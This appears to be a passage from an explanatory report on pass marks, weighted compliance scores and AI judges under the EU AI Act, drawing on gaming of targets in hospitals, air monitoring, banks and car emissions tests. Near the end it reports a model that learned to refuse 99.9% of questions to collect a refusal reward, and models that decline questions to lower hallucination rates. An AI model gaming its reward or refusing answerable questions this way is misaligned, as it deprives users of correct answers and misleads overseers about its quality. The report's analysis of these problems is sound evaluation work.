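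A larger sample reduces both the risk of failing a good model and the risk of passing a bad one. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* describes how to plan a test with an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of acceptance against the true defect rate. The planner chooses a quality level that should nearly always pass, another that should nearly always fail, and an acceptable risk of error for each. If a model with a true score of 92% should pass 95% of the time and one with a true score of 90% should fail 95% of the time, the test needs about 2,200 graded answers and a pass mark of about 91%.

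These methods assume that the tester has already corrected for known systematic errors, and that the property is defined well enough to have essentially one true value. But the Chinese list includes "harming the national image", and two honest graders could disagree about whether a given answer does that. A guard band calculated from sampling error alone would not cover that disagreement.

### A pass mark where the law gives none

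Under the EU's AI Act, a provider has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a formula for resistance to attacks, which also falls under Article 15:

pass mark = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the level the provider claims in its technical documentation, δ is the largest decline the provider will tolerate, and the floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims 96%, tolerates a decline of 3 points and has a floor of 90%, the pass mark is 93%. Software checks the system against the pass mark before each release and stores all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can challenge them.

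That improves on an unexplained threshold, but the provider still has a lot of control. If it claimed only 92%, its pass mark would drop to the floor of 90%, so a provider gains by claiming less. The choice of δ can also decide the outcome. In one of Paul and Nandy's case studies, a financial advice chatbot's hallucination rate rose from 3.2% to 7.1% after three updates to its document collection. (They measured this on 500 fixed questions, and 7.1% of 500 is 35.5, so the figure must be an average or a count of something other than answers.) They don't apply the formula to hallucination, but subtracting these rates from 100% gives scores of 96.8% before the updates and 92.9% after. If the provider had claimed 96.8% and the floor were 90%, a δ of 3 points would put the pass mark at 93.8% and the chatbot would fail, while a δ of 4 points would put it at 92.8% and it would pass.

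Paul and Nandy warn of "misplaced confidence" in a pass, because a pass shows only that a system met the criteria in the software at the thresholds someone set. They report the attackers' success rates in the attack test that the chatbot failed, but not the pass mark, so readers can't judge how badly it failed.

### Averaging ratings from 1 to 5

A pass mark for quality usually applies to an average rating, and statisticians have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to average ratings. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens divided scales into four types, according to what one can infer from their numbers.

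| Scale | What the numbers convey | Example | Suitable summary, according to Stevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Category only | Code numbers for types of error | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Order | Ratings from "very poor" to "excellent" | Median |
| Interval | Order and equal distances | Temperature in Celsius | Mean |
| Ratio | Order, equal distances and a true zero | Number of false statements | Mean, and comparisons such as "twice as many" |

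On an ordinal scale, any set of numbers in the right order is as good as any other, but the choice can change which system has the higher mean. Suppose assistant A gets a 4 for each of ten answers, while assistant B gets eight 5s and two 2s. B has the higher mean, 4.4 to A's 4.0. If answers rated 1 or 2 mislead customers, the bank might replace the values 1 to 5 with 0, 1, 6, 9 and 10. The order is the same, but A now averages 9.0 and B 8.2.

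Stevens himself accepted that means of ordinal data often lead to useful results. Frederic Lord, a test theorist, defended the practice in 1953 with a story about numbers on football shirts. First-year students complain that their numbers are unusually low, and a statistician settles the matter by calculating a mean, although the numbers are only labels. The mean is useful here because the students' question was whether their numbers were unusually low. But Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke showed in 2018 that treating ordinal ratings as if they were equally spaced can create false differences, hide real ones and even reverse them.

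The dispute doesn't matter for comparing two systems if, for every rating, one system has at least as large a share of answers at or above it as the other. That system's mean can't be lower under any numbers that preserve the order of the ratings. The dispute does matter for A and B, which don't meet this condition because B has more 5s but also more 2s.

Stevens would allow the median, which is 4 for A and 5 for B. It favours B whatever numbers the bank uses, but the two poor answers don't affect it. A regulator would learn more from the share of answers at each rating. The share rated 1 or 2 is 0% for A and 20% for B, and the regulator could set a limit on it. That share is on a ratio scale, so nobody has to decide how much better a 5 is than a 4.

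### Weighted sums in GOVLLM

Combining different properties requires another decision, about how much each one matters. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, presents GOVLLM, open-source software that scores a language model's answers while people use it. Small language models act as judges and give scores from 0 to 1 on criteria such as transparency and data privacy. The overall compliance score is a weighted sum,

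S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is the score on one criterion, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The organisation that runs the software chooses the criteria and weights, and GOVLLM can use the resulting scores to decide which model should handle a task.

A weighted sum lets strong criteria compensate for weak ones. Suppose there are five criteria with a weight of 0.2 each. A model that scores 0.95 on four of them and 0.30 on data privacy gets

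0.2 × (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.30) = 0.82

and ranks above a model that scores 0.80 on everything. GOVLLM can prevent this with a minimum for each criterion. If the minimum for data privacy is 0.5, the software excludes the first model, whatever its total.

These minimums would also solve the problem with China's 90% pass mark, which lets good answers on other subjects make up for failure on a whole category of risk. But they need more data, because a score on one criterion rests on fewer judgments than the total and so varies more by chance. Each extra minimum also gives a good model another chance to fail. A regulator should probably reserve them for failures that good results elsewhere could not make up for.

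The criteria may leave out something as important as whether the answer is true. Dussert tested the judges with 20 yes-or-no questions, four for each of five criteria, and none of them covers this. In one test case, a patient on anticoagulants asks about ibuprofen, and the model wrongly replies that the combination is safe. That answer scores 0 for transparency, partly because it doesn't suggest seeing a doctor. The same wrong advice with suitable caveats could score much higher.

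### How well GOVLLM's judges agreed with a person

Dussert alone labelled 49 cases, each a prompt and an answer, and compared four small models with those labels. Each criterion had ten cases, except prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions to the model), which had nine. Averaged over three orderings of the questions, agreement ranged from 51.5% for Mistral 7B to 69.1% for Microsoft's phi4-mini. Random guessing would give about 50%, since every question had two possible answers.

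Changing the order of the four questions sometimes had a large effect. Agreement dropped from 77.5% to 52.5% for Phi4-mini on data privacy, and from 80% to 55% for Google's Gemma 3 on transparency. Mistral was unaffected, but it was also the least accurate. Dussert puts the uncertainty of an agreement rate on a single criterion at about ±15 percentage points if all the questions are independent. Because the four questions about a case are related, the true figure is closer to ±30 points.

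A panel that gave each criterion to its best judge reached 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for the best single judge. This gain was almost guaranteed because the panel's judges were chosen and scored on the same 49 cases. On those cases, using the best judge for each criterion can't do worse overall than using any one judge throughout. Dussert regards the result as direct support for using specialised judges, but a fair test would need new cases.

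The judges also scored the four models' own answers to 48 prompts, and the average scores ranged from 0.913 to 0.928. The judges disagreed with a person so often that this 0.015 spread is far too small to show which model complies best. Dussert describes the compliance score as a statistical estimate that should not replace a formal legal audit where the stakes are high.

### Two weightings that reverse a ranking

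Dussert's results for the original question order also show how much the weights matter. Suppose a bank wants to choose one of the four models as its judge by combining each model's agreement scores on the five criteria. It could weight the criteria equally. But if it mainly cares that its assistant admits uncertainty and never poses as a human expert, it could reasonably give transparency half the weight and divide the rest equally among the other four.

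| Judge | Transparency | Mean of the other four | Equal weights | Half the weight on transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 52.5% | 77.0% | 72.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 80.0% | 62.5% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 | 75.0% | 62.3% | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 54.3% | 51.9% | 48.4% |

Phi4-mini goes from first place to third, and Gemma takes the lead, although no score has changed. Gemma overtakes phi4-mini once transparency has more than about 35% of the weight. Both weightings are defensible, but a supplier that saw the scores before setting the weights could choose whichever suited its product. Fixing the weights before testing would prevent this, and publishing the separate scores would let a buyer with other priorities apply its own weights.

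Stated weights can also be misleading. If every model scores between 0.95 and 0.97 on data privacy but between 0.4 and 0.9 on transparency, transparency will largely determine the ranking even when the two have equal weights.

### Continuous scores and disagreement between judges

More broadly, Dussert argues against one-off verdicts. An audit describes a system at one moment, but the system's behaviour can change afterwards because people use it differently, even if nobody alters the software. Dussert calls the belief that it remains compliant a "compliance fiction" and points out that the AI Act requires risk management throughout a system's life. Dussert therefore treats compliance as a score that the operator should keep measuring. With a pass mark of 0.80, models scoring 0.99 and 0.81 would both pass, but tracking the score would show a model falling from 0.99 to 0.81 before it failed.

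This is a strong case for keeping the score alongside the verdict, but a bank still needs a verdict because it has to decide whether to use the model. GOVLLM itself sets minimum scores, requires a person to approve a model before use, and suspends a model whose score falls too far. Each of these thresholds can produce the same two kinds of wrong decision as any other pass mark, and will do so more often if the software checks a noisy score against it every day.

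Dussert also objects to averaging away disagreement between judges. If one judge scores an answer 0 and another scores it 1, the mean is 0.5, the same as if both had given 0.5. GOVLLM is designed to calculate the variance of the judges' scores too, and to send the answer to a person if it exceeds a set limit. In Dussert's tests, phi4-mini scored one of its own answers 0.0 and Qwen3 scored it 1.0. Dussert argues that such disagreement can reveal a legal grey area, where a person should decide.

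Sending that answer to a person is clearly better than recording 0.5. But the disagreement may only mean that one of the judges is bad at the task, which is likely when their agreement with a person is between 51.5% and 69.1%. Several judges could also approve the same violation, and nobody would review it, because Dussert found that small models tended to answer "compliant" by default. In normal operation, GOVLLM assigns each criterion to a single judge, so there is no second score to compare. Several judges score the same answer only in a separate testing mode, and Dussert leaves testing whether their disagreement identifies grey areas to future work.

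Human review also takes staff. The chatbot in Paul and Nandy's case study answers 12,000 queries a day, and its operators reviewed 50 of them. If judges disagreed about 5% of the answers, people would have to review 600 a day.

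## What happened when other regulators relied on scores

For decades, governments have used scores and pass marks to regulate hospitals, air pollution, banks and cars. In each field, researchers have found independent ways to check the official figures, so there is good evidence about when a target improves a service and when it improves only the reported number. Scores can also mislead when nobody has manipulated them.

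### How people read numbers

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 people chose between options that were each better in one respect. The researchers randomly selected which attribute to show as a number and which to show as words, symbols or a bar. In one experiment, people chose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. When the rating was a number and the price was a row of cash symbols, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel. When the price was a number and the rating was a row of stars, 33.0% did.

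Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*. It doesn't seem to be caused by numbers conveying more information. In another experiment, participants chose which of two employees to promote, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. They had a key that translated each phrase into a percentage, so "almost certain" meant 95%. The employee more likely to advance got 32.7% of the votes when both attributes were in words and 27.9% when both were in numbers, a difference that could be chance. The share was 44.2% when only the chance of advancement was a number, and 21.8% when only the chance of staying was.

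The effects were mostly small to medium, from about 0.25 to 0.62 on Cohen's h. This measures the difference between two percentages, and 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The effects persisted when participants had money at stake. They disappeared when the numbers were hard to compare, such as 51/68 and 23/92 instead of 75/100 and 25/100, which suggests that people favour numbers because they are easy to compare. People who said they were comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, while actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. Officials who work with figures every day may therefore have little protection. However, most participants were online panel members making a quick choice, and a regulator with weeks to read a file may behave differently.

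Giving a range instead of a single number did not remove the effect. Ranges also convey uncertainty, but many experts leave them out for fear that readers will stop trusting the figure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read only an estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence warning that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the figure was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop from 4.52 to 4.31 was not statistically significant.

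Across four experiments, giving a range with a number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in whoever produced the number. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, some readers of an article saw that unemployment was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They considered the figure less certain than other readers did, but trusted it about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes a growing body of research in which openness about statistical uncertainty does not undermine credibility.

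These results give experts little reason to hide a margin of error, but they don't show that readers use one well. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, participants considered the figure about equally uncertain. People may notice a range without asking whether it is wide enough to affect a decision, so it probably helps to state whether a legal limit falls inside it.

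### Incredible certitude

A margin of error usually covers only the chance variation in a sample. The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career studying the uncertainty it leaves out. In *Acceptance speech*, Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which disappears in large samples, from what economists call identification problems, which come from weak data and limited understanding and remain even in large samples.

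Missing data are a simple case. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 former patients whether they caught an infection there. Of the 800 who reply, 80 say yes, or 10%. If none of the other 200 caught an infection, the true rate is 8%. If all of them did, it is 28%. Asking 100,000 patients would not narrow this range if a fifth of them still didn't reply. A hospital that reports 10% assumes that the patients who didn't reply had the same infection rate as those who did. A statistician can calculate a very small margin of error around 10% without testing that assumption.

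*Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) lists six forms of "incredible certitude", or certainty that the evidence cannot support. One is "conventional certitude", which means treating a figure as accurate because everyone has agreed to use it. Manski's best-known example is the "score" that the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives to proposed laws. In 2010 the CBO estimated that the health care reform would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although nobody could predict the effects of such a large reform so exactly. Another form is "wishful extrapolation", which means assuming, without good evidence, that what happened in one setting will happen in another.

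Manski thinks this certainty does practical harm. It leads policymakers to choose the policy that would be best if the estimate were right, see little value in research that might improve the estimate, and neglect strategies that would work tolerably well under several possibilities. He rejects the common excuse that officials and the public can't cope with uncertainty, and the experiments on trust partly support him.

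### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Other problems begin when people know they will be judged by a number. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, formulated his law in 1975. The Bank had hoped to use interest rates to control the money supply, relying on a relationship between the two that had held in past data. After a 1971 reform, banks competed much harder for deposits and the relationship broke down. Goodhart concluded that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes", as worded in *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006).

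In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law while writing about the evaluation of social programmes. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more open it is to corruption and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of his cases, a school programme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, paid contractors according to pupils' test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the test. Goodhart's law implies that the scores stopped reflecting what pupils knew, and Campbell's implies that the teaching also got worse.

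Institutions keep relying on numbers even though such failures are well known. The historian Jerry Muller, in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), attributes this to three beliefs: that standardised measures can replace judgment based on experience, that publishing them makes institutions accountable, and that rewards and penalties tied to them are the best way to motivate people. *Metric fixation* is his term for holding on to these beliefs despite evidence of harm. He thinks measurement works best when professionals use the results to improve their own work, with little money or reputation at stake.

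Theodore Porter, a historian of science, gives a political explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Experts whom the public trusts can rely on their judgment, whereas those under suspicion adopt strict numerical rules to show that they are impartial. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed formal cost-benefit analysis as railways, power companies and rival agencies challenged its dams and canals. French state engineers, who had more prestige and less outside opposition, could use calculations more flexibly. On this account, a number may spread more because people distrust the institution using it than because the number is good.

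In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power describes how British governments demanded audits to keep control as they handed more work to semi-independent bodies and contractors. Auditors could rarely judge the quality of teaching or medicine directly, so they checked whether an organisation had procedures and records for managing quality. Organisations then put effort into producing records that an auditor could check. Power calls such audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people without revealing much about the work itself.

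Muller, Porter and Power help explain why officials want numbers, but they do not show how often a particular target fails. Finding that out requires an independent measure of what the target is meant to measure.

### Star ratings in the English health service

From 2001 England's Department of Health gave hospital trusts (the public organisations that run hospitals), and later ambulance services and others, an annual rating of zero to three stars. The ratings combined about 50 kinds of targets, but a few "key targets", mostly for waiting times, mattered most. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", newspapers published the results, and six of the first twelve chief executives whose trusts got no stars lost their jobs.

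The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, according to official figures. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

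Inspectors also found much gaming. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a third of services, staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes, which left a spike in the records just below the limit. The share of emergency calls that a service classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and services differed on when they started timing a response. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours of entering. To meet a target for finding patients a bed, staff in some places put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

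In the most serious case, a hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and this was probably an underestimate. The waiting time for new patients did fall, so the reported figures were accurate and an audit of them alone would have found nothing wrong.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody audited the data systematically. They call this the "audit hole", and suspect that a government eager to announce success had little reason to look for problems. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. The figures come from different kinds of checks on different services, so they don't give a national rate.

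Combining the targets into stars also hid differences between departments, since a three-star trust could contain a dangerously bad department and a trust with no stars could contain an excellent one. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

### Evidence that the targets worked

Bevan and Hood also report patient surveys, which give some independent evidence on emergency departments. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but if the surveys were even roughly right, the official figures were clearly too high. Still, the rise in the survey figure suggests that patients did get faster treatment.

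For planned operations, the best evidence comes from *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, a 2010 comparison of England and Scotland by the economist Carol Propper and colleagues. Both countries had the same kind of health service, but only England combined strict waiting-time targets with public ratings and threats to managers' jobs. The researchers compared how waits changed in the two countries over the same years, to cancel out developments common to both. The targets reduced waiting times in England. The researchers also looked for the harm that critics expected, but found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

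That doesn't contradict the case of the eye patients, because a single hospital can do a lot of such harm even when it isn't widespread enough to affect national averages.

All four UK countries adopted the eight-minute target for ambulance services, but only England ranked services publicly by it. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports how many English services met each of four standards, out of 32 in the first year and 31 in the last.

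| Standard | Role in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target until 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

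Performance improved where a rating depended on it, but by the last year it had got worse on the standard that no longer counted. Gaming exaggerates the improvement in the first row but is unlikely to explain all of it. The worst service reached 42% of life-threatening calls in time in 2000–01, and the worst in 2004–05 reached 68%. Changing times from just over eight minutes to just under could produce that rise only if about a quarter of all calls had taken just over eight minutes. In Wales, where missing the target had few consequences, the government lowered it from 75% to 65% and then to 60%.

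Bevan and Hamblin argue that public embarrassment caused the difference. They draw on Judith Hibbard's experiment with hospitals in Wisconsin. A widely publicised report ranked one group on deaths and complications, managers of a second group received their results privately, and a third group received no report. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. Patients didn't switch to better hospitals, and managers hadn't expected them to, but managers of hospitals with poor results worried about their reputations.

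The longest-running American scheme of this kind began in 1989, when New York State started publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. By 1992 the state had the lowest adjusted death rate in the country. Critics found that such reports give surgeons a reason to turn away difficult cases, and those patients would not appear in the figures. The improvement could therefore reflect better surgery, easier patients or both. A Scottish scheme published clinical results without ranking hospitals. This avoided embarrassing anyone, but hospital staff rarely used the data.

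### Air quality on unmonitored days

Air quality monitoring shows how accurate measurements can still give a misleading average. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to determine whether counties meet its limits for particulate matter, the small particles in smoke and exhaust. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads. Daily monitoring costs about twice as much as monitoring every sixth day, so the EPA lets many sites monitor every sixth day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead.

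Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate particle pollution on all days around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. On average, pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the level of the annual limit, and it was close to zero when recent air quality had been good.

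Weather and working patterns are unlikely to explain this, because a six-day cycle falls on a different day of the week each time. Zou also found no gap around sites that measured every day. After 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared, even though the official calendar continued.

Local governments seem to have played a part. When they expect bad air, they can issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and these warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on monitored days. That difference amounts to only around 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so factories or other polluters probably also cut back on monitored days.

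This effect can change whether a county passes when its average is close to the limit. Suppose the annual limit is 15 micrograms per cubic metre, a county's monitored days average 14.5, and pollution is 7% higher on the other five days of each six-day cycle. The true average is then 14.5 × (1 + 5 × 1.07)/6, or about 15.3, which is over the limit. This could happen even if every reading were correct, and more years of readings on the same schedule would not reveal the problem.

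### Banks' reports of their own risk

Large banks calculate a number that partly determines their own capital requirement. For each trading day, a bank estimates its *value at risk*, a loss it should exceed on only one day in 100. Under the rules in force for most of the period studied, a bank's capital requirement for trading losses was based on a ten-day version of this figure, multiplied by three. If losses exceeded the daily estimate too often, regulators could raise the multiplier to as much as four.

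Suppose a bank's honest ten-day estimate would be $100 million, which requires $300 million of capital. If the bank reports $80 million instead, it needs only $240 million. If regulators later impose the maximum multiplier, the requirement rises to $320 million. The bank saves $60 million of capital now but risks needing an extra $20 million later, when raising money may be easier.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, counted "exceptions", the days on which a bank's losses exceeded its own estimate, to test whether banks under-reported their risk. A bank that reports honestly should have about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, however much risk it takes. Across 497 quarterly observations of large banks between 2002 and 2013, the average was 0.54, close to the expected figure. But the estimates were least reliable during the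 financial crisis, when regulators most needed them. The average was 0.09 before the crisis and 1.52 during 2007–2009.

A sudden crisis could produce that pattern without any dishonesty, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with itself over time. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the average number. They also used a rule that subjects banks with five or more exceptions in a year to closer scrutiny. A bank with four has a strong reason to be careful, while one with five already faces much of that scrutiny. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as those just below.

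Some banks above the threshold may have had worse models, although Begley and colleagues think it unlikely that model quality changes sharply at exactly that point. Their study covers only trading, but evidence from banks' lending supports their interpretation. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied loans that several banks had made jointly. Among banks that shared a loan, those with less capital reported lower risk to regulators.

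### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

For many years, European regulators measured a new car's carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, using a fixed, published pattern of speeds. Manufacturers could prepare for that pattern and exploit tolerances in the procedure. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that emissions on the road were roughly 9% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and about 40% above it by the mid-2010s.

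In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee compared cars' official fuel-consumption ratings with records of how much fuel Dutch drivers bought. The gap between the two grew sharply as the EU introduced binding emissions standards based on the ratings, so part of the reported improvement occurred only in the test and not on the road. Car buyers gained on balance, Reynaert and Sallee estimate, but the extra emissions harmed everyone else. The ratings misled buyers about fuel costs, but gaming the test was cheaper than building more efficient cars, and manufacturers passed on some of the savings in lower prices.

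Volkswagen went further and installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced nitrogen oxides only during them, so its cars passed in the laboratory. In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagen diesels and drove them on ordinary roads, where the cars emitted about 5 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The EU has since added emissions tests on the road.

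### What separated success from failure

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed how much it matters who does the measuring. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the limit when the true level was higher. For a random selection of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

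Predictable schedules are a separate weakness, since the American air monitors were independent of the polluters and still missed the dirtier days. Measuring more often helped. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% around sites that measured every third day, too small to distinguish from chance, though he warns that polluters may still be able to game this schedule. Keeping the dates unannounced would be another remedy. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on.

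Surprise checks are harder to combine with the public rankings that worked in Wisconsin, because hospitals and patients have to understand what a ranking means. Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the procedure in advance and the details afterwards. A hospital would know that inspectors will check waiting times, but not in which weeks or clinics.

Even a good test needs a separate check on outcomes. Patient surveys, satellite images and measurements on the road all revealed problems that the official scores had missed. The banks' regulators could already check outcomes by comparing each estimate with later losses, but the penalty came too late to deter a bank that was short of capital. Such a check therefore works only if its consequences outweigh what an organisation gains in the meantime.

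Targets also worked better when they measured something people wanted for its own sake. Patients benefit directly from a shorter wait, but a low laboratory reading helps nobody unless the car is also cleaner on the road. Even so, waiting time is only one part of care, and the eye patients were harmed in a part that nobody was measuring.

Regulators can still use strong incentives. Bevan and Hamblin point out that if nobody has reason to game a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously, as the Scottish reports on clinical results suggest. They conclude that protection against gaming must be designed in from the start. There is no such protection when a company tests its own AI system on questions it chose and reports the score to an authority that has no separate record of errors in use.

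## How scores can improve when the system does not

A supplier that tests its own system can raise its score without improving the system, even if it acts honestly. Developers use scores to choose training data, write instructions and decide which version to release, so they favour whatever raises the score. Goodhart's law therefore applies even to developers who have not noticed the flaw in a test.

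*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes an accident of this kind. The researchers were training models that search for information, using reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. They wanted the model to decline questions it couldn't answer, so in one experiment they added a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing, and the model ended up refusing 99.9% of the time. Presumably it was so rarely right early in training that it earned more by always refusing than by trying for the larger reward for a correct answer. The model's hallucination rate would have been close to zero, even though nobody had meant to game it.

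Intent matters if an authority wants to punish someone, but it matters less for interpreting a score, because the same checks mostly work whether the score was inflated deliberately or by accident.

### Declining to answer

An assistant can lower its hallucination rate by declining the hardest questions. If the rate is a share of all questions, declining at random lowers it too. An assistant that gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong can cut its rate from 30% to 15% by declining 500 at random, but customers lose 350 right answers. An assistant that can tell which of its answers are doubtful does much better, because most of the answers it withholds are wrong.

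*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, shows how much a model's hallucination rate depends on how often it declines to answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave responses that matched the facts 38.8% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%. Llama's caution was clearly worthwhile here, since users got far fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones.

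Greater caution can also reduce answer accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller version of one of them, Trust-Align, and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger. Much of the drop came from declining questions that other models answered correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to Trust-Align, which learned to abstain whenever the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, while the test also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. Still, none of the trained models clearly improved on the existing trade-off between attempting questions and abstaining correctly, and had instead moved to a more cautious point on it.

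To see whether a model has become better at abstaining, a tester has to compare it with others at the same answer rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives the example of a model that has a hallucination rate of only 0.05% but answers only the 5% of questions it is most confident about. Another model with a higher hallucination rate might be just as accurate if it did the same.

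### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of AI models favour guessing over admitting uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors. A model can't learn a birthday from a pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but that answer earns nothing on a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the paper, points out that a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, whereas "I don't know" has none.

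Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a quality score from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest refusal could score lower than an invented answer.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions.

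| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini in the ordinary test, even though it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess puts it ahead without changing the model itself. For every 100 questions, it then gives about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones, which raises its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%.

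The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is above zero, the score for declining. Multiplying by 1 − t turns that condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

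p > t

A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5, 3 points when t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points when t = 0.9. A model with 80% confidence in an answer should give it when t is 0.75, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, but not when t is 0.9, because it would lose a point on average. Setting t to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Error penalties are an old idea in school examinations. Stating them to the model is less common, and Kalai and colleagues think it makes the comparison fairer. If the penalty is hidden, one model may answer more often than another only because it acts as if wrong answers were penalized less.

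### How models respond to a stated penalty

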